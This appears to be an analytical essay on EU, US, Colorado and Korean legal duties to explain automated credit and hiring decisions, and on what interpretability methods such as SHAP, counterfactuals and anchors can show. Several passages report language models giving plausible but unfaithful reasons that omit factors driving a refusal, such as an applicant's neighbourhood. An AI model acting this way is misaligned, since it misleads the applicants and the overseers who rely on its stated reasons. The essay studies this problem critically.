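# When Oversight Laws Demand Explanations That Current Interpretability Cannot Deliver

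## Explanations, opaque models and kinds of impossibility

Lenders, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Legislators have responded by requiring someone to explain such decisions to the person affected, the staff who run the system or a regulator. The European Union's data protection law and its AI Act impose such duties, and United States lenders have long had to give reasons for turning down a borrower.

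Many of the systems covered by these duties are hard to explain because nobody wrote the rules they follow. A training procedure adjusted millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fitted past data, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the model produced a particular output. Computer scientists call a model a black box when people cannot follow its path from input to output by inspecting it, even with full access. Interpretability is the study of how models produce their outputs, including the internal workings of neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current AI. Whether a firm can obey a duty to explain depends on which model it uses and what counts as an explanation.

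### One refused loan, three ways of deciding

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of €10,000, the lender refuses, and she asks why.

In the simplest case the lender uses a scorecard, a table that awards points for facts about the applicant and sets a minimum total for approval. She gets 45 of a possible 80 points for income, 40 of 70 for her payment record (she missed one instalment), 35 of 50 for time in her job and 50 of 60 for how little of her card limit she uses. Her total is 170, and the minimum is 190. With a clean payment record she would have scored 200 and got the loan. The scorecard shows exactly how the decision was made, but even here the "main" reason depends on what her score is compared with. Compared with the maximum score, she lost the most points on income, 35 against 30 for the missed instalment. If the typical successful borrower scores 50 for income and 68 for payment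 record, the missed instalment is the main reason.

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a small number, and the model adds up these numbers. In the common "gradient-boosted" variety, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that ensembles of this kind dominate credit benchmarks. Nobody can keep five hundred trees in mind, although each one is easy to read, and the effect of the missed instalment now depends on the applicant's income, her job and any other features on the same branches. When she asks "why?", she could mean which facts weighed most in her case, what change would have altered the decision, or how the trees treat applicants in general. The usual response is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method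 produces after the output without changing the model. SHAP values, for instance, divide the prediction among the input features using a formula from game theory. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the decision.

Finally, the lender pastes the application into a language model and asks for a decision with reasons. Those reasons are simply more output, though the fluent prose or neat codes make this look like the easiest system to question. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and gave each one twice to four small open models, once as filed and once with two figures changed. They replaced the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share with those of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region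 with a similar income level. Everything about the applicant stayed the same. With one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate for applications from Hispanic areas of New York was 54.7% as filed and 34.0% after the swap. The models had to pick their reasons from nine standard codes, such as debt ratio, credit history and collateral, and none of the codes names the neighbourhood (unless "other" counts). An applicant who was refused as filed but would have been approved after the swap could therefore receive a plausible list of reasons that left out the neighbourhood figures.

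The models in that experiment are small by current standards, and the researchers changed the income figure together with the minority share, so the gap does not isolate race. The experiment also does not show that lenders use these models. Some lenders do, however, already use neural networks to decide consumer credit. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reported that Affirm, a US buy-now-pay-later lender, runs an underwriting model at US checkouts that uses the transformer design also used in language models.

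### What an explanation explains

An explanation of one decision (a "local" explanation) can differ sharply from an explanation of the whole system (a "global" one). Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a model may give income half the weight across all applicants and still turn down one applicant because of her credit history. Telling her the general weights would then mislead her about her own case. This problem hardly arises with the scorecard, because the same sheet explains both the system and each decision.

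Explaining a model is also different from justifying a decision. An explanation describes how the decision came about, while a justification, as defined in *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), adds the reasons the decision was right and just. In one of Górski's examples, a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan had she been 50 or younger. This explains the refusal well but does not justify it, and the applicant could use it against the lender in court. Górski wants courts to read the right to an explanation as covering justification too, by analogy with judges, whom people expect to give legal reasons rather than describe their brain activity. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a higher court can test a judge's reasons against the statute and the record, whereas a lender could write a decent justification for almost any refusal, including one based on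 the applicant's neighbourhood. A justification protects the applicant only if she also has a reliable account of what the model did, so Górski asks for both.

Reliability here means faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and a plausible explanation as one that convinces people. Either can occur without the other. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where legal consequences follow, because the reader acts on it. Language models can easily produce such explanations. Many write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before or alongside the answer. This text can set out a valid route to the answer while omitting factors that affected it, as *State over Tokens* (2025) describes. Faithfulness is also difficult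 to check because nobody can observe the reasoning process directly. Researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

An applicant may still learn nothing from a faithful explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Their test starts with every model the lender might be using that gives this applicant the same result, then discards those for which the same explanation would be wrong. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other applicants, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of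 approval and refusal than the starting set could. They prove that several popular post-hoc methods fail this test when nothing limits how complex the model may be.

### Why legislators want explanations

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) observe in *Get Your Act Together* that computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a means to an end, usually accountability. What a good explanation contains therefore depends on how its reader intends to use it.

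To contest the decision, the refused applicant needs evidence that the lender had her facts wrong or relied on something it should have ignored. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who hears "insufficient credit history" and can neither verify the assessment nor compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds that counterfactuals, like other common methods, are of limited value for contesting a decision. Knowing that €200 more a month would have secured the loan does not tell the applicant whether the lender was entitled to refuse without it.

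Or she may accept the refusal and want to know what to change before she applies again, which researchers call recourse. Even a true reason may not be enough for this. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact bars admission by itself. A language model given the full rules correctly cited the assets, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. An explanation gives recourse only if it addresses every independent ground for the refusal. Of 17,859 explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, 37% left the applicant with no route to approval through the facts they cited, though the strongest models offered a route in 92 to 99% of refusals with several grounds. The rules in the study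 were exact and fully known, so opacity did not cause these failures.

The lender's staff need explanations to catch errors, such as a refusal based on a mistyped income, before the letter goes out. A regulator wants to know whether the lender is breaking the law across thousands of cases, which one applicant's explanation can't show. Approval rates may not show it either. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no gap in refusals with one of their models, Mistral-7B. Yet when it refused both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reason codes for the version from the minority area in 12 of 15 combinations of state and ethnic group, so those applicants had more to fix before reapplying.

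### The early view that explanation is feasible

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, argued in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that the difficulty was smaller than it looked. They define an explanation as an account, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases ended differently or two different cases ended the same way. Explanations take time and effort, so society does not demand them from every decision-maker. The group argues that society does so when the decision affects someone else, there is value in knowing about an error, and there is some reason to suspect one.

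One can answer the three questions without looking inside the model, for example by rerunning the application with a higher income and seeing whether the result changes. A court does not need the flow of bits through a computer, just as it does not need the signals in a bank manager's neurons. The group proposed a separate explanation system that produces a simple rule for the case at hand, and counted the rule as faithful if its predictions match the model's on that case and on small variations of it. This test is looser than the one in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, because a rule can match a model's outputs on similar cases without reflecting how the model produced them. Using this test, the group concluded that the explanations the law requires of humans are generally feasible for AI, though sometimes onerous, and recommended the same standard for both for now. It did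 not consider the human standard especially high, noting that people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues' conclusion rests on premises that later work has tested. One is that training already gives models fairly simple decision boundaries, so that small changes in an application do not change the result erratically. Günther and colleagues show how much the conclusion depends on this premise, since the methods they study are informative when the model is simple enough but not when its complexity is unbounded. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also expected difficulty when nobody could list the relevant factors in advance. An investigator cannot find proxies for age in data that never recorded age. The lender must also have stored what went into the decision, which a person does more or less automatically but a computer system does only if it is designed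 to.

### Four things called impossible

Firms and scholars who object to a duty to explain often say that compliance is impossible. "Impossible" covers four situations, which call for different responses.

Some explanations are mathematically impossible, so no amount of skill or money can produce them. Two theorems limit how short a completely faithful explanation can be. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model on at least one input, because otherwise its program would compute the model and be shorter than the shortest program that does. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a model's expected log-perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) plus the length of a completely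 faithful explanation cannot fall below the complexity of the environment, apart from comparatively small terms. In a complex environment, either the model predicts poorly or the explanation is too long for anyone to read.

Suzuki and Wang infer that regulators should assume explanations are never completely faithful. That follows for explanations of a whole system, but the refused applicant is asking about one decision. Rao also proves that an explanation of a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate within that region. Neither theorem shows that her question has no answer.

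**Beyond present methods.** Nobody knows how to meet some demands on AI, even though no theorem rules them out. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as largely unsolved, even for models whose internals are public. Proving from a language model's internals that nothing in it penalises an applicant's neighbourhood looks like the same type of task. Narrower aims may be within reach. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a full understanding of how AI agents behave over long tasks as far beyond current capabilities, but work on particular safety-critical mechanisms as tractable in the near term. Claims about what current methods cannot do should be dated, because a new method can overturn them.

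**Some explanations are possible only with access that the duty-holder lacks.** Lenders are often in this position. Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty to explain an individual decision on the deployer, which uses the system, rather than the provider, which develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market. Agarwal and colleagues cite figures showing that 38% of mortgage lenders had adopted AI by 2024, and that 63% of those relied on third-party products. The vendor may keep the system's workings secret, and Górski notes that when several firms share the development, each may know only its own part. Access can also be lost over time. If the lender deleted the inputs, an explanation that was available on the day it refused a loan may be impossible for anyone to produce a year later. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that when records are missing, US courts can draw inferences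 against the party that could have supplied the information.

Some explanation requirements are possible to meet but costly. Firms may have to store every input, build an explanation system and train staff to use it, and these expenses weigh most on small firms. Changing the model is another such expense. A lender that cannot explain its ensemble of trees can go back to a scorecard and explain every refusal, but it loses some accuracy. The size of that loss is disputed. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes the ensembles' advantage over simple models as too large for institutions to give up. Górski, drawing on research among banks, reports that they tend to settle for simpler models that are accurate enough.

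## What oversight laws ask to be explained

Where the refused applicant lives and how much of the decision the lender left to software determine who owes her an explanation. An EU resident could turn to three laws, each of which entitles her to something different. An American applicant's right to an explanation is decades older than machine learning in lending. It is narrower, but its terms are more exact than those of any newer rule.

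### Data protection law and the purchased score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data, whether it makes automated decisions about her. If so, the controller must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The duty covers at least the decisions described in Article 22, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically.

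The word "solely" could have made the right useless in lending. Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency and have an employee take the formal decision. The agency can say that it decides nothing, and the lender can say that a person decides and that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the applicant could otherwise get the information from nobody, because the lender generally does not have it. The ruling places the duty to explain on an agency in SCHUFA's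 position, which has access to the model.

The judges did not decide how much SCHUFA had to disclose. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, quotes Advocate General Pikamäe's earlier, non-binding opinion to the court as requiring sufficiently detailed explanations of both the calculation method and the reasons for a certain result.

The court addressed the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The court suggested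 that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation or close to one.

The duty still applies when trade secrets are involved. A controller that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the controller's interest against the applicant's. Austrian law had generally denied access that would endanger a business secret, but the EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

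"Actually applied" in effect requires a faithful explanation, so a plausible story about the score is not enough if the model worked differently. A faithful explanation is harder to keep brief when the model is complex, though the theorems on whole-system explanations do not rule out a short and faithful answer about one customer's result. The court's own suggestion makes compliance easier still, since anyone who can rerun the model can find out how a different income would have changed the result. But such an answer describes the model's behaviour without giving the principles behind it. National courts will have to decide how far it meets the demanding standard the judgment sets.

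### Credit assessments that involve automation

The recast Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, fits the €10,000 loan better. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, and member states have had to apply their national laws implementing it since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), the consumer has rights whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. She therefore has these rights even if an employee signed off on the decision, and she need not show that the lender drew strongly on the score.

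If she asks, the lender must give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive groups these rights under "human intervention", which implies that someone at the lender should be able to discuss the explanation with her.

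The directive places the duty to explain on the lender, while *SCHUFA* placed the GDPR duty on the credit agency, so an applicant can ask both. A lender that buys its scores may know too little to answer, and Article 18(8) contains no exception for a lender whose supplier keeps its method secret. The practical remedy is for the lender to secure the information by contract before using the score.

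### Three duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, access to public benefits and assessing creditworthiness. Information about such a system is supposed to pass from the provider to the deployer, then to the staff who oversee it, and then to the person affected.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system lacks this ability has nothing to describe under that item,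 but must still meet the general duty of transparency.

*Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These tasks determine how detailed the explanation must be. A loan officer needs to know when the model tends to be wrong and what its score means, and she can learn much of that from test results without any account of the model's internals.

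*Article 86* gives affected people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer makes based on output from an Annex III system, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR excludes by referring to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

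This leaves room for argument about how much a deployer must disclose. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights, and should include the system's purpose and the specific data used. That reading suits the purpose of contesting a decision, but the article's wording could also support a much thinner explanation, such as that the model produced a score, an employee gave it great weight, and the main elements were income and payment history.

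Two features limit what Article 86 adds. First, it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for consumer loans it will usually add little to the credit directive. It matters more in hiring, education and public benefits, where a person often makes the final decision and no comparable sector law exists. Second, Article 13 requires enough transparency for providers and deployers to meet their obligations in Section 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A provider can therefore argue that it never had to build a system capable of supporting the explanation its customer must now give.

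### When the AI Act's duties begin

Published accounts give different start dates. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 for Article 86. Leaseurope (2026), the trade association for leasing companies, reports that the provisions on high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

The difference comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start to a decision that technical standards and other support were ready, with latest start dates in case that took too long. The adopted regulation drops the condition and sets the dates that Leaseurope gives.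 Its stated reason is that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late.

The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2, so they apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus does not change Article 86 or the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. So the right to an explanation under Article 86 formally already applies.

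A lender has two good arguments that Article 86 does not yet help anyone. The first is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Section 1, do not apply until December 2027. The second is the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2), which the Omnibus rewrote. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before Chapter III starts to apply, the Act now applies to its operator only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts operators of unchanged systems from everything in the Act, including Article 86, except the bans on certain practices. A private lender that installed its scoring model in 2026 and leaves the design alone might never owe an explanation under the AI Act. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design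 stays the same.

### Reasons for refusal in US lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a creditor that refuses credit, or takes certain other "adverse actions", to give the applicant a statement of specific reasons or a notice that she can request one. The creditor generally has to do this within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The duty applies whether the creditor used a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network to decide.

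Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the statement to give the principal reason or reasons. Telling an applicant that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, which again requires faithfulness. The creditor must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

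The commentary also offers methods for choosing the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Other methods that produce substantially similar results are acceptable.

On the refused applicant's scorecard, the choice of comparison group could put either income or the missed instalment first. With only four factors, the lender could list both. When a model has hundreds of features, many more could fill the four places in the list, and the comparison group can determine which ones she is told about.

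The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has withdrawn the circulars that applied these duties to complex algorithms, but the statute and the regulation remain in force.

### Colorado's narrower notice

Colorado replaced a demanding duty to explain AI decisions with a lighter one before the first took effect. Its 2024 AI law would have required a deployer to state the principal reason or reasons for an adverse decision, and how and to what degree the AI system contributed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

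The new law covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing, insurance, lending and public benefits. A deployer has 30 days after an adverse outcome to give the consumer a plain-language description of the technology's role, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the notice must describe the decision itself and provide a simple way to request more information about the system and the data it used. The consumer can correct inaccurate data and ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration.

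Developers must give deployers documentation of intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and instructions for human review. None of these items explains how the system reaches a particular output.

The duties begin on 1 January 2027. In May 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay them. The attorney general has until the same day to adopt rules clarifying what the notice after an adverse outcome must contain, so the level of detail required could still change. The law gives consumers no new right to sue. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the firm 60 days to fix it before taking action.

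### How drafters allowed for technical limits

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets out the principle in Article 3 that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Article 34 requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening, to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria used to reach it and an outline of the training data, within the limits of what is technically feasible.

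The Korean clause limits the duty to explain but doesn't remove it, so a business whose model yields only approximate criteria would have to explain those. The clause doesn't settle whether feasibility refers to the model the business chose or to the models it could have chosen. A lender that chooses a neural network is partly responsible for its own difficulty, because a scorecard would have made a full explanation feasible. If feasibility refers only to the chosen model, that lender still has a lighter duty than one that chose a more transparent model.

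The AI Act's standard for human oversight became less strict during drafting. In 2021 the Commission proposed that overseers should "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), a Harvard reading of the proposal. The final Article 14 requires them to be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", and only "as appropriate and proportionate". Even the 2021 wording did not require an account of the model's inner workings. The Berkman Klein Center took the technical side of that wording to mean that engineers could accurately describe what the system can and cannot do.

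The duty on data quality changed in the same way. The 2021 proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Almost no large dataset meets that test. The final Article 10 requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete, given the system's purpose.

A third change affects every technical requirement for high-risk systems. Article 8 of the European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), required such systems to comply, taking into account their intended purpose and the risk management system. Only Article 9, on risk management measures, referred to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The final Article 8 extends that reference to all the requirements in the section, including Articles 13 and 14. A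 provider can therefore argue that what counts as sufficient transparency depends on what the field knows how to do.

Article 14 requires providers to build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible". Where they cannot, the article still provides for measures that the deployer can carry out. The phrase therefore affects where the safeguards go, but people must still be able to oversee the system effectively. The duty to interpret output depends more on current methods, because it takes into account "the interpretation tools and methods available".

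GDPR Article 15(1)(h), Article 18(8) of the credit directive and the US duty to give specific reasons all create duties owed directly to the refused applicant, and none has a comparable feasibility clause. Article 86 allows exceptions only where other EU or national law creates them. EU law therefore makes allowance for the state of the art when regulating the provider who builds the model, but not the lender who has to explain its output.

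### Four levels of demand

These duties differ in how much someone must know about the model to perform them. The table starts with the least demanding. Article 86 appears twice because it requires two things.

| Level | Duty | Who owes it to whom |
|---|---|---|
| The system's role in the decision | Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer to consumer |
| | AI Act, Article 86 ("role of the AI system") | Deployer to affected person |
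| Principal reasons | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditor to applicant |
| | AI Act, Article 86 ("main elements of the decision") | Deployer to affected person |
| Logic applied | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person whose data it processes |
| | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditor to consumer |
| | Korea's AI Basic Act, within feasible limits | AI business to affected person |
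| | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, within the state of the art | Provider to deployer and its overseers |
| Internal mechanism | None | |

A deployer can describe the system's role from its own procedures: what the model received, what it produced and what the employee did with the output. To give the principal reasons for a decision, the deployer must know which factors mattered most in that case. To describe the logic applied, it must also explain how those factors led to the result, although *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* leaves room for doing this through counterfactuals. The placement of Articles 13 and 14 among these requirements is the least certain. Test results can satisfy much of what they require, and only the duty to make output interpretable comes close to requiring an account of the system's logic.

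None of these laws requires a firm to give an applicant, employee or customer an explanation of the internal mechanism, meaning the computation inside the model that produced the output. Regulators' powers come closest to such a requirement. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can obtain a high-risk system's source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other ways of checking have failed. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, order the operators it supervises to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them.

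An official could use that power to ask how a neural network reached a decision. The operator would have to hand over what it has and explain what it knows, but the power does not oblige anyone to build only models whose mechanism they understand. For a large network, the AI Office might receive the code and billions of learned parameters, which the developers cannot interpret either.

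## What explanation methods show about scoring models

SHAP values, counterfactuals and anchors are the common post-hoc explanations for tabular data, where each row lists named facts about one applicant. Each explanation gives an exact answer to a narrow question about the model, but it is harder to say what a refused applicant can infer from that answer.

### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender applies only two yes/no tests, one for income and one for debt. Half of all applicants pass each test, and the results of the two tests are independent. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. It might be using either of two rules:

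| Tests passed | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, refused | 0, refused |
| Income only | 0, refused | 0.5, approved |
| Debt only | 0, refused | 0.5, approved |
| Both | 1, approved | 0, refused |

An applicant fails both tests and asks why the lender turned her down.

SHAP starts from the average score of all applicants and divides the gap between that average and her score among the facts about her. To do this, the software fixes some of her facts, lets the others vary as they do across all applicants, and averages the resulting scores. Call that average v(J) when J is the set of fixed facts. The effect of fixing one more fact, j, depends on which facts are already in J, so the formula averages over every order in which one could fix all d facts:

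$$\phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J\cup\{j\})-v(J)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in J come before j.

Two facts can be fixed in two orders. Under rule A the average score is 0.25, because a quarter of applicants pass both tests and score 1. Fixing the income test as failed first lowers the average to 0, a change of −0.25, because everyone who fails that test scores 0. Fixing it after the failed debt test changes nothing, because the average is already 0. The SHAP value for income is the mean of −0.25 and 0, which is −0.125, and the value for debt is the same.

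Under rule B the average is also 0.25, because half of applicants pass exactly one test and score 0.5. Holding the income test at "fail" first leaves the average at 0.25, because half of the people who fail it pass the debt test and score 0.5. Holding it at "fail" second, after the debt test, lowers the average from 0.25 to 0. The SHAP value for income is again −0.125, and so is the value for debt.

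The applicant receives identical SHAP values under two rules that treat every other kind of applicant differently. If she later passes one test, she gets the loan only under rule B, and if she passes both, only under rule A. The SHAP values correctly show that her two failures pulled her score equally far below the average, but they don't show what would happen if she passed.

A counterfactual explanation answers that question for one alternative. The software looks for the smallest change to her facts that would reverse the decision. Under rule A she must pass both tests, and under rule B she needs to pass only one, so here the two rules give different counterfactuals. With real data, someone must first decide how to compare €200 of income with a year in the same job. The software then usually searches by trial and error and stops at a close alternative without proving it is the closest.

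An anchor is a condition that the applicant meets and that usually leads to the same decision. Its coverage is the share of all applicants who meet the condition, and its precision is the share of those who get the same decision as she did. Under rule A, "failed the income test" has a coverage of one half and a precision of 1. Under rule B, its precision is only one half. Including both failures in the anchor raises its precision to 1 but reduces its coverage to a quarter.

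### When an explanation carries information

From the SHAP values, this applicant could rule out some scoring rules, such as one that scores 1 for passing at least one test, which would have produced −0.375 for each failure. With only four kinds of applicant, one explanation can exclude many rules. Far more rules are possible when a model uses dozens of facts measured on continuous scales, and Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation still excludes any of them.

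In the November 2026 version of their paper, an explanation is informative for samples of n applicants if

$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

Here F<sub>predict</sub> is the set of possible models that give this applicant her actual score, and F<sub>explain</sub> is the subset for which her explanation would also be correct. S is a random sample of n other applicants, and a set followed by a bar and S means the patterns of scores that models in the set can produce for that sample. The explanation must rule out at least one pattern for some samples that could actually occur.

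This is a low bar, because an explanation passes even if it limits the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around the applicant. Repeating her score to her fails, although it is perfectly faithful. Reporting the slope of a decision tree's score at her exact position also fails. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so reporting it rules out only trees that split exactly at one of her values, and moving such a split by a cent produces a tree that treats everyone in the sample the same way.

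Several popular methods fail too, unless the applicant knows something about how complex the model is:

| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the applicant knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (slope of the score) | Any smooth function, even with a limit on its slope | The slope and its rate of change both stay within fixed limits |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one per feature | The model is a single tree with limited depth |
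| Anchor with precision below 1 | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth, or the score changes no faster than a fixed rate and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |

In the proof for SHAP, her SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for people, real or hypothetical, who match her exactly on at least one fact. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of a million other applicants in a tiny leaf that contains nobody who matches her on any fact. One could therefore change the lender's decisions about all those applicants without changing her score or SHAP values.

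Two kinds of explanation are informative about other applicants' decisions, however complex the model is. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 identifies a region in which everyone gets the same decision. A counterfactual that is certain to be the closest does the same, because everyone nearer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as her. Günther and colleagues call this a "strong" counterfactual and note that practical software does not guarantee it. For tree models, the obstacle is the amount of computation, since an ensemble divides applicants into a finite number of boxes that a computer could in principle check.

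The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as they do not overlap). If the model might be a tree of any depth, a regulator who collected the SHAP values from ten thousand refusals still could not rule out with certainty any pattern of decisions about other applicants. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some patterns improbable, which might be enough for a regulator.

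Limiting a model's complexity does not always make SHAP informative either. Suppose two facts always move together, such as salary and income tax. The usual version of SHAP varies them separately, so it scores nonexistent people with high salaries and almost no tax. The model can treat these imaginary people in any way without affecting a real applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case of this kind, SHAP is uninformative even for a very simple class of models. A dishonest lender can exploit the same weakness. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* notes that an adversary can fool SHAP through the unrealistic inputs it uses.

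### What the theorems leave open

The theorems assume that facts vary continuously, so that two applicants almost never share an exact value. Real credit files contain many yes/no entries and whole numbers. An explanation can exclude more on such data, as it did with the two tests.

A real ensemble is also limited in size. If a lender adds up five hundred trees of depth four, the total behaves like a single tree with a depth of at most 2,000, because each tree can be attached to the leaves of the previous one. SHAP is informative for trees with that limit. But the proof uses more applicants than the tree can have leaves, which here could mean 2<sup>2000</sup> people, so the applicant can take little comfort from the positive result. Günther and colleagues measure whether an explanation carries information, and leave how much it carries to later work.

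They also do not claim that the explanations are false or useless. A data scientist looking for a bug can treat SHAP values as a hint and check them, but a loan applicant usually cannot check what she is told. If she hears that earning €200 more a month would have secured the loan, that covers only an applicant who earns exactly €200 more. She will naturally assume that €250 more would also be enough, but with an unrestricted model this does not follow. Such information, which the EU Court of Justice has suggested might be enough, therefore tells her less than it seems to.

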